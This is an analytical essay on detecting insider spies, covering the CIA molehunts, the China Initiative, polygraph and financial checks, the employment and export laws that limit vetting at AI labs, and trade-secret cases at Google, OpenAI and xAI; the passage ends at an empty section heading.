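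Golitsyn arrived with one real lead, a Soviet agent known as "Sasha" who had worked for the CIA in Germany. He thought the man's surname began with K and ended in "ski". He picked Klibanski, the birth name of an officer named Peter Karlow, from a list of CIA staff with Slavic names. The FBI investigated and concluded in 1963 that Karlow was not Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway. The following year Golitsyn supplied more details that led to Igor Orlov, a contract agent who had stopped working for the CIA in 1961.

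In October 1964 Golitsyn named five CIA employees as KGB agents and said there could be 30. He had inside knowledge of only one of the five, Orlov. He had read their files, which Angleton gave him, and reasoned from how he thought the KGB worked. The suspects had all served in Berlin in the late 1950s, as many loyal officers had.

Angleton and Golitsyn also dismissed contrary evidence by assuming that the KGB had sent any Soviet defector who contradicted Golitsyn. David Murphy, the head of the CIA's Soviet division and one of the suspects, passed an FBI review in 1965 and another by Angleton's own staff in 1970, but Angleton still distrusted him. They had set the base rate near certainty and counted every denial as deception, so no evidence could have cleared anyone.

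The CIA reviewed the files of "scores" of officers, according to Royden. A retired FBI official estimated that the careers of up to 50 loyal CIA officers suffered, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy*, while the writer David Wise counted more than 120 people, according to the Deseret News. Congress later compensated Karlow and the family of Richard Kovich, another of the five. The hunt also hampered the CIA's real work, because Angleton believed that the KGB controlled nearly every Soviet source the agency had.

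Foreign spies did work in the CIA during these years. *Of Moles and Molehunters* (Cram, 1993) mentions two: Karl Koecher, who worked for Czech intelligence, and a long-term Chinese agent. Angleton's hunt found neither.

The suspicion spread to Canada. Clare Petty, a member of Angleton's staff, cast doubt on Leslie James Bennett, who worked for the Canadian police's security service. The service dismissed Bennett in 1972, although he had passed his polygraph tests and there was no substantial evidence against him. Petty eventually applied the same reasoning to Angleton and concluded that Angleton was either a giant fraud or a KGB agent.

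### Scientists with ties to China

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter Chinese espionage and technology theft. One of its stated aims was to deal with "non-traditional collectors", such as researchers in laboratories and universities. Several of its cases against academics rested on undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions, so prosecutors were treating an unreported foreign contact as a crime in itself, not just a warning sign.

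Some prosecutions under the Justice Department's China Initiative failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021 after a jury could not reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, and the department ended the initiative the next month. Neither man was charged with espionage. In an earlier case, in 2015, prosecutors accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, of sending China the design of a restricted device, then dropped the charges after experts explained that his emails described something else.

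Collaboration with Chinese universities was common among American scientists, and universities often encouraged it. A sign that so many innocent people show has a low likelihood ratio, even if every recruited scientist shows it too. Searching mainly among Chinese-born researchers also produces false alarms mainly among them. Nowrasteh counted 184 China-born spies identified over 30 years, about six a year. He thinks that is enough to justify excluding people whom the authorities have specific reason to suspect, but not banning travel and immigration from China.

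### Whether imperfect checks still deter

The calculations so far concern people who have already begun to spy. Checks might also deter some people from starting. After his arrest, Hanssen said that if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, "I would never have done it".

His behaviour partly supports this. He broke off contact with the KGB in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew the FBI and CIA had begun a new search for spies. He attributed the break to guilt and religious confession, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General was sceptical because both events had made his exposure more likely. But his reckless approach to a Russian officer in 1993 suggests that fear of detection did not always restrain him.

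A check can deter spying even if most of the people it flags are innocent, because a would-be spy cares only about the chance of being caught. Suppose an employee expects to take five polygraph tests in a career, each at the strict setting. If the results were independent, a spy would have about a 67% chance of failing at least one. About 2% of innocent employees would also fail at least one, or roughly 190 in a workforce of 10,000.

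The results are unlikely to be independent, because someone who passes once may well pass again. Ames told the CIA Inspector General that passing in 1986 had given him confidence and made him less anxious. The KGB advised him to relax. A weak test can therefore reassure someone who has already started spying.

The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deters some people and prompts some confessions, but only because employees believe it works. The council warned that officials may also come to believe in the polygraph and neglect other precautions. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's national security division asked for random polygraph tests. The bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives. Their concern was reasonable, but the refusal left Hanssen facing almost no checks.

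An innocent person can usually settle a doubt raised by financial disclosure, but an innocent employee who fails a polygraph has no document to produce. The CIA officer whose spending aroused suspicion in 1988, for example, could show that the money was a spouse's inheritance. This advantage over the polygraph may matter more than the accuracy of financial disclosure.

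## What a private AI lab may lawfully ask and can find out

The CIA eventually read Aldrich Ames's bank records without telling him. An AI company that suspected an engineer of selling its secrets could not do that, because US law lets federal agencies obtain records that employers cannot. The company would also have to follow employment and privacy laws written for ordinary jobs, even if the engineer could copy its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

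The table compares what a federal agency can learn about its cleared staff with what a private employer can learn in California, where most of the leading US labs have their headquarters.

| Sign | Federal agency | Private employer in California | Main laws that bind the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign contacts and travel | Compulsory reports; border and airline records | Answers to questions it asks everyone in the same role; records of work travel | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act; Immigration and Nationality Act; California's rule on personal social media |
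| Money and debt | Financial disclosure forms; credit reports; bank records; reports of large cash transactions | Credit reports for certain jobs, with consent; no bank records | Fair Credit Reporting Act; California Labor Code |
| Access to data | Logs of everything done on its own systems | The same, if it tells staff | Electronic Communications Privacy Act; California privacy law |
| Attitude and conduct | Interviews with colleagues and neighbours; polygraph tests; medical information, with consent | Its own records and managers' observations; outside investigators' reports, with consent | Americans with Disabilities Act; Employee Polygraph Protection Act; Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act |

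### Questions about foreign ties

A lab may ask its staff whether they have a second job, take money from a foreign government or belong to a foreign talent programme, which recruits scientists to work for another country. It should ask everyone in the same kind of job the same questions, because Title VII forbids discrimination by national origin. A lab that questioned only its Chinese-born engineers would give them good evidence for a lawsuit.

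Title VII makes an exception for jobs with a national security requirement under a statute or presidential order, such as a clearance. Most jobs at AI labs have no such requirement. Executive Order 12968 prohibits discrimination by national origin even in clearance decisions, as a nominee told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) in a written answer.

The Immigration and Nationality Act stops most employers from hiring or dismissing people because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents (green card holders). It does not protect people on work visas, although section 1981, a civil-rights law from 1866, may protect some of them. An employer may require citizenship only if a law, regulation or government contract does. Export law does not, because it treats permanent residents and refugees like citizens. Some companies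 have misread export law, and in 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company's export checks had led it to demand unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

Checking employees' answers is harder for a lab than asking the questions, because a lab, unlike a government agency, cannot compare a travel report with border records. California also forbids employers to ask for access to personal social media unless they reasonably believe it is relevant to a misconduct investigation. Lyons (2026) said in *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee that American companies "operate blind" because nobody has to disclose links to a foreign state. On this account, a technology company cannot know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme tied to the Chinese military.

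Lyons, a former CIA officer, has some incentive to describe companies as helpless because he co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps them counter economic espionage. A lab can at least ask employees whether they have a second salary. If an employee lies and the lab finds out, it can dismiss them without proving that they spied. Such a lie is also a stronger warning sign than silence, as it was on Benjamin Bishop's clearance form.

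### Bank records and credit reports

Congress responded to Ames's arrest with a law that, since 1994, has required staff with access to the most sensitive government secrets to agree in advance that investigators may see their bank, credit and foreign travel records. Investigators may use that consent only in certain circumstances, such as when they have credible information that the person has unexplained wealth or too much debt, or when secrets have leaked and the person had the opportunity to leak them.

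An employer has nothing similar and can usually get a credit report at most. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell the person in writing and get their permission first. Before acting on the report, it must also give the person a copy and a summary of their rights.

California goes further and bans employers' credit checks except for eight kinds of job. One exception covers people with access to trade secrets, so a lab could probably check an engineer who handles model weights but not a receptionist. The employer must also state in its notice to the employee which exception applies, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1785.20.5*.

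Labs can therefore use credit reports but not bank records, which are more useful, since Ames's credit report showed nothing unusual in 1990. A lab could ask its most trusted staff to declare outside income, but it could not check their answers against their bank accounts.

### Hiring an outside investigator

Many employers pay a specialist firm to look into a candidate's past. In California, this work usually falls under the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which covers reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, according to Mitratech's *Notice Regarding Background Investigation Pursuant to California Law*. A search for foreign influence fits that description fairly well.

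Before ordering an investigative consumer report, an employer must explain the nature and scope of the inquiry in a separate document and get written permission, and federal law has a similar rule, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*. The candidate can ask for a copy. They can also inspect the investigating firm's files, although the firm may usually withhold its sources, according to Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009). An employer that breaks the rules can owe the candidate $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is more.

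California requires an employer to make a disclosure and get permission "at any time" it seeks a background report, according to the findings of a California bill published by LegiPlex. Federal law is somewhat different. A private lab that vetted employees continuously in California would therefore need to do both for every check.

Lyons told the senators that the rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". This concern has some merit, since a recruited employee who read the report would learn which contacts the lab knew about. Robert Hanssen followed the FBI's inquiries by searching its case system for that kind of information.

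California employers do not have to disclose a background report or get the person's permission when they order it because they suspect that person of wrongdoing or misconduct, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows. The federal act has a comparable exception for investigations of misconduct at work. A lab whose logs show an engineer copying weights at night can therefore hire an investigator without telling the engineer. It cannot do this for each new graduate, and holding a Chinese passport would hardly count as grounds for suspecting wrongdoing.

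### Polygraphs, health and politics

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, or even suggesting, a lie detector test. It does not apply to government employers, and federal agencies may also test the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors. A private lab would break the law if it copied the CIA's routine tests, but those tests failed to expose Ames, so the lab would not lose much by going without them.

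One exception matters to an AI company. An employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph during an investigation of a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if:

- the employee had access to what was lost;
- the employer has a reasonable suspicion that this employee was involved;
- the employer explains both points in writing beforehand.

The employee can refuse a polygraph test. The employer cannot dismiss anyone for refusing or failing one without other evidence. The National Research Council gave the government similar advice about failed tests.

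The polygraph act, ICRAA and the federal credit-reporting law all give an employer more freedom once it suspects a particular person. This distinction makes sense given base rates, because checking someone who had access to leaked material is far more likely to find a spy than checking a random employee. But the extra freedom doesn't help a lab when a recruited employee has done nothing visible yet and there is no loss to investigate.

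Psychological signs are mostly off limits. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not ask applicants about their health before offering them a job, and may ask current employees only when the question is job-related and necessary to the business. Alcoholism can count as a disability. An employer may discipline someone for being drunk at work, but it could not lawfully collect the psychiatric and drinking histories that come first in Shaw and Sellers's model. California also bars employers from controlling employees' political activities, so a lab there would have a weak legal position if it questioned someone like Ana Montes about her opinions. The lab would lose little security by not asking, because Montes only learned from such questions to hide her views.

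### Monitoring computers in the US, Britain and the EU

Employers have the most freedom when monitoring their own computer systems. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages but allows it with consent, which companies normally get through a policy that staff sign when they join. Logging who opened which file doesn't involve interception. California requires larger companies to tell employees what personal data they collect and why. The state also requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so listening to calls is legally riskier than logging downloads.

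Labs with offices in London, Paris or Zurich face stricter rules. Britain's main data protection law, the UK GDPR, requires an employer to have a lawful reason for monitoring and to collect no more than it needs. Intrusive monitoring calls for a written assessment of the risks to staff beforehand. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as a suspected crime.

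The GDPR sets similar requirements in the EU. EU regulators doubt that an employee can freely consent to monitoring by an employer, so a signed policy is a much weaker legal basis for monitoring than in America. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data on political opinions and ethnic origin. In Germany an elected works council normally has to agree before a company introduces monitoring software.

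The European Court of Human Rights set out the main test in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* in 2017. A company had dismissed an engineer after reading his private messages to his brother and fiancée on a work account. The court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they never established whether the company had warned him how closely it would monitor his messages, had a good reason to do so, or could have used a less intrusive method. A lab would be well placed under this test if it logged access to model weights and told staff so, but not if it read everybody's chat messages for signs of resentment.

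Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

The law on nationality differs too. Britain's Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race, so treating people worse because they are Chinese citizens is normally unlawful, though the act allows proportionate steps to safeguard national security. The EU's racial equality directive doesn't cover differences of treatment based on nationality, but some member states' laws do.

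### What export law already asks

Export law, however, requires companies to consider nationality. Under the deemed-export rule in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If a French engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, the company has exported it to France and may need a licence.

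Defence, aerospace and chip companies have been subject to the rule for decades. They manage it with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

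Such a plan is harder for an AI lab to apply than for other companies. They keep controlled information in files, which they can lock, but a powerful internal model may produce it on request, for instance during a test of whether the model can help design a chemical weapon. The article therefore advises labs to log what staff type into internal models and what the models produce. A lab could also use this log to investigate someone it later suspected of spying.

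For screening people, Just Security points to section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military technology. It deals with employees of foreign companies that receive American defence technology, so a US lab can borrow its test but cannot rely on it as a permission. Under the section, nationality alone does not bar anyone. The company may rely on a security clearance from the government of the country where it is based, or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, including China. These include:

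- regular travel there;
- recent or continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals;
- business relationships, a home or a salary there;
- anything else that suggests the employee might divert the technology.

An employee with such contacts is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

The test is fairer than a ban by passport, and its question about a foreign salary is a good one, but its questions about travel and contacts are weaker. A loyal engineer whose parents live in Shanghai will visit regularly and call every week. If, to use invented figures, 80% of recruited employees and 40% of innocent Chinese-born ones had such contacts, the likelihood ratio would be only 2. A lab that applied the presumption strictly would end up excluding people by origin.

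A lab may also need a licence before it shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, however well that person does in screening. BIS lets nationals of partner countries see certain technology without one, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The lab must apply for each person separately, include their résumé, and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision. For military data under ITAR, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that labs may have to keep some staff out of tests designed to draw out weapons information, while leaving them free to use the models for other work.

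### The letter of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement went well beyond the usual deemed-export rule because it controlled access to the models themselves, regardless of their output. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason, though he cited powers over civilian technology that a rival's military intelligence might use, according to 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg had obtained.

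Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its announcement said the order covered foreign nationals, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The letter itself used the term foreign persons. The difference affects many people, because green card holders are foreign nationals but not foreign persons.

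The order seems to have had little to do with spies. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the models' vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, but that decision applied only to those two models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to The Information, cited by Just Security.

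A week before the letter, the president had signed an order that took a different approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The help it lists includes "assisting with personnel vetting", but it does not specify what the agencies would check or what they would tell the company. It set a 120-day deadline, which fell on 3 October.

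The government's control over the labs increased over the summer. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, put "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the government's reviews of new models, because the government backed them with the threat of export controls.

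In August leading AI companies agreed to a framework for these reviews, but the administration has not published it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, companies may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and during that time the framework reportedly requires detailed logs and limits access by the company's own employees. As described, the limit applies to employees in general, not only foreign ones. If so, it is an ordinary need-to-know rule that would also restrain an American-born spy.

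### The argument over foreign staff

On 13 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on suspicion of planting a recording device in its headquarters. Prosecutors had not charged him with espionage for a foreign government by 18 October, though they later alleged contact with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), quoting the Washington Post, reported that the arrest revived an old demand, with Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire arguing that the industry should concentrate on hiring US citizens. In March, the Pentagon had complained in court papers about Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China.

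The case for excluding foreign nationals rests partly on practical concerns. Chinese law can punish citizens who refuse to help the state, as Lyons told the Senate, and a foreign government can pressure an employee's relatives who still live in its country. American investigators cannot easily check the background of someone who grew up in Chengdu or Riyadh. The U.S. government itself normally gives security clearances only to U.S. citizens.

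Alfozan's case is a poor argument for barring foreign persons, though. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had a green card. He was therefore not a foreign person under export law, and the bar would not have applied to him. Extending the bar to green card holders would conflict with the ban on citizenship discrimination, unless the government ordered the extension. Most of the recent offenders in Herbig's study were also born in the United States, so a bar on non-citizens would not have excluded them. Because the study covers Americans, it cannot show whether non-citizens are more or less dangerous.

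The loss of talent would be very large. About 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in Just Security. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, so the share who are foreign persons must be lower. The same article cites another count, in which 38% of researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degree in China. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team has called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them. OpenAI gains from hiring them, but these figures support her view of their importance.

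The civil-rights groups Asian Americans Advancing Justice and the Asian American Scholar Forum had a different objection. They campaigned against the China Initiative because it cast suspicion on people for their ancestry, and its failed prosecutions were good evidence for this. In a survey of about 1,300 Chinese-American scientists that Xie and colleagues published in 2023, about 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. The survey measures fear, and the scientists answered while the initiative was still running or had only just ended. But frightened scientists may leave, and they are less likely to tell an employer about an approach from a foreign official. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended that universities deal with foreign influence on research by requiring full disclosure of outside ties and treating concealment as misconduct.

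Graduated vetting is the main alternative. The SL5 Task Force, which is drafting a security standard for AI labs facing the most capable foreign intelligence services, proposes that vetting, monitoring and access controls increase with the sensitivity of the job. Just Security suggests what the levels could be.

| Access | Suggested vetting |
|---|---|
| Most employees | Immigration status, and a search of government lists of restricted people and organisations |
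| People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities | A review of substantive contacts |
| People who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, the factors in the government's clearance guidelines, and continuous vetting |

This tiered system puts the most intrusive checks on the fewest people, which limits false alarms, and it can apply to citizens as well as foreigners. The middle level is meant for a minority but might take in most of the technical staff, because engineers at a leading lab often use unreleased models in their daily work. A lab could avoid this by reserving the middle-level review for people who run the dangerous tests. At the top level, a California lab cannot legally run the government's continuous checks on bank and travel records, and it must ask the employee's permission each time it pays someone else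 to look.

Just Security suggests two ways to fill that gap. Federal agencies could do the sensitive checks under NSPM-11, keep the details and give the lab only a recommendation. Or Congress could override the procedural rules in ICRAA and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs, leaving the laws' other protections in place. The second option would change less than it seems to, because the suspicion exception already covers the most urgent cases.

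Both proposals would leave an engineer exposed to mistakes made in secret. Brian Kelley lost 21 months of his career to such a mistake at the CIA, in a system with far more safeguards than a company's human resources department. Executive Order 12968 gives people who are refused a clearance a written explanation, as full as national security allows, and a chance to appeal. Neither proposal, as Just Security describes it, includes equivalent protections for an AI researcher, but Congress could make them a condition of any override.

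## What thefts at AI companies show, and which signs a lab can use

No court has found that a foreign intelligence service directed the employee in any of the best-known thefts at AI companies, so these cases are an imperfect guide to spies. They are still closer to a lab's situation than the Ames and Hanssen cases, because they happened at private companies that could not read anyone's bank records.

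### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train its AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024). His job entitled him to read material of this kind, so the warning sign was where he sent the files.

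A recruiter began introducing him to companies in China in 2021, according to The Wire China. In June 2022 a startup called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and was running it while Google still employed him. His contract forbade outside work directly related to Google's business, and he never told Google about either company.

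| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Copied the files | Its logs recorded the transfers, but nobody noticed them |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for Rongshu | Nothing about Rongshu |
| 24 November 2023 | Presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Nothing |
| 2 December 2023 | Copied more files | Noticed, and questioned him six days later |
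| December 2023 | Had an intern swipe his badge while he was in China | Nothing |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | He told his manager by email |
| 28 December 2023 | Tried to open many internal documents, some of them closed to him | Its logs recorded the attempts |

The interview on 8 December was Google's best chance to catch Ding. An investigator interviewed him by video at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China, where Ding was. The investigator later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

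Google accepted Ding's assurance, much as the CIA was reassured by Ames's polygraph in 1991. A search of Ding's earlier transfers would have exposed him, but Google ran one only three weeks later, after someone outside the company told it about the presentation in Beijing. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". Google's security staff testified that each day one of their systems records about 3 trillion data points and another records six million uploads and downloads. Google's parent company had about 180,000 employees at the time, so the second figure is roughly 33 transfers per person. The volume is a fair excuse for missing the first year of copying, but a poor one for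 December, when an investigator was already looking at one named employee.

Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that Google's systems would raise an alert if someone's badge and login appeared in different places, but no alert exposed Ding. Prosecutors had a reason to describe the controls generously, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. The intern testified that people often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring office attendance in 2023. If so, a mismatch would usually have meant that someone was dodging the attendance rule.

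### What the courts decided about China

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the trade secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

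Chhabria had ruled earlier that a theft can be economic espionage even if no foreign government sponsored it, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors only had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit one. They pointed to his application for a talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with state-controlled companies. But those dated from the autumn of 2023 and later, months after most of the copying. Chhabria told prosecutors in June that they had never connected the copying to the application or the plans, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

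The judge wrote in his ruling that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. At most, Ding had come to hope that he could make money from it (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding's lawyers had argued that he never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026).

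Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the investment firm behind the Beijing event, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

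On this evidence, Ding was a thief who wanted to found a company, not a recruited employee. He gave himself away by advertising his Google experience on stage, which no handler would have allowed. An engineer who copied the same files for an intelligence service and then quietly went back to work might still be at Google, undetected.

### OpenAI, xAI and the chip industry

The OpenAI case came to light much faster. On 30 September 2026, staff found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room, about two days after someone had installed it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), security cameras had recorded the engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it or attend meetings there. OpenAI said its own AI models helped it understand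 the device and trace its origin. It dismissed Alfozan and called the FBI. The company has found no sign that he took model weights or source code, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). A review of his file access might therefore have shown nothing.

Alfozan has been charged with intercepting conversations but has not been convicted. By mid-October the government had not said whether it thought he was acting alone or for a foreign state, according to the Washington Post, quoted by Slashdot. Prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" in asking a judge to keep him in custody (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). That is an argument about flight risk, and it would apply to many rich expatriates who had never intercepted a conversation.

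The charged OpenAI engineer also had a one-way ticket out of the US (Constantin, 2026). One-way tickets are still a poor warning sign for a lab, because an employer normally can't see private bookings and many foreign engineers fly home one way when they leave a job. The tickets may appear in these cases partly because prosecutors look for travel plans, which bear on custody.

In the xAI case, the alleged beneficiary was an American company, OpenAI. xAI accused Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer and a Chinese national, of taking secrets about its chatbot Grok, and it sued OpenAI, alleging that it had encouraged him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She said xAI had shown that eight employees left for OpenAI at about the same time, but had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff,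 Code* (2026). She dismissed an amended version for good in June. Konduparty (2026) reports that she considered asking job candidates about their previous work a routine part of hiring, and that OpenAI said Li never worked there.

Those rulings cleared OpenAI but did not decide what Li had done. The FBI opened a criminal investigation, which the lawyer Sarah Tishler said would depend on whether he took trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit (Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*). An investigator who started from Li's nationality would have looked for links to China, but the accusation concerned a competitor in California.

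Public accounts of chip cases contain less about warning signs. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in southern California, took more than 3,600 files from a company whose sensors detect missile launches. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Gong is a dual citizen of the United States and China, so a ban on foreign persons would not have kept him out.

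### How these cases differ from the government ones

Ambition appears in the company cases. Ding wanted to run a company, and xAI says Li was on his way to a rival. Debt and drinking, which take up so much of the record on Ames, hardly appear in these cases.

Some of this contrast comes from differences in the records. Ding's prosecutors needed to prove only that he took trade secrets and why, and nobody has published an inquiry into his marriage or finances. If a trial record doesn't mention debt, that is much weaker evidence that the person had none than if a post-arrest review doesn't mention it.

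Even so, undisclosed outside work looks like a more useful sign for a lab than debt. It breaks a clear rule, and Ding lied when an investigator asked about it. Ding's lawyers told the jury that Silicon Valley engineers commonly explore starting a business before they resign. If that is right, a side project by itself is a weak sign, much weaker than a salary from abroad that the employee has denied in writing.

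A planned move to a rival is harder to use as a warning sign. Thieves often plan to change jobs, but so do many honest colleagues. If every thief were about to leave and one innocent employee in ten left in a given year, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and any thieves who stayed would lower it. For spies it could be far lower, even below 1, because a foreign service usually wants its source to stay in place, so watching leavers is mainly a defence against people like Ding.

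Sudden wealth is close to useless as a warning sign at a successful lab. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and a listing can make ordinary engineers rich. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, sold his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker and had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Purchases like those would have stood out at the CIA in 1989 but would be unremarkable at a lab where colleagues are selling shares.

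Google had logs of Ding's transfers, just as the FBI had logs of Hanssen's searches. In both cases, nobody examined the logs properly until something else had already pointed to the man.

### What the labs say they do

The labs have become more open about the threat, though they disclose little about how well their defences work. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation:

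- OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.
- Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It says that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.
- Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

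Anthropic also told investors, in the filing for its share listing, that people using false identities have applied for its jobs and that it expects more such applications. It warned that foreign states and competitors might pressure employees after they join. Checking documents during hiring may expose an impostor, but an employee recruited later has a real name and degree, and often several years of good work at the company.

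An earlier Anthropic policy was more open about the limits of the company's defences. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for a new model, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The policy did not require this standard to withstand "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request it. A foreign service would most want to recruit these employees. Their exclusion suggests how hard the problem was for a leading lab at the time.

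Judging by the government cases, tenting is a good measure because it limits what any one person can betray. Hiring former intelligence officers is harder to judge. They know how foreign services work, but some will have trained at agencies that could read bank records and test anyone with a polygraph. Nobody outside the labs has published detection or false-alarm rates for the labs' monitoring. Ding's trial is the closest thing to an outside test of such a programme, and it showed that Google's had performed badly.

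### Four tests for each sign

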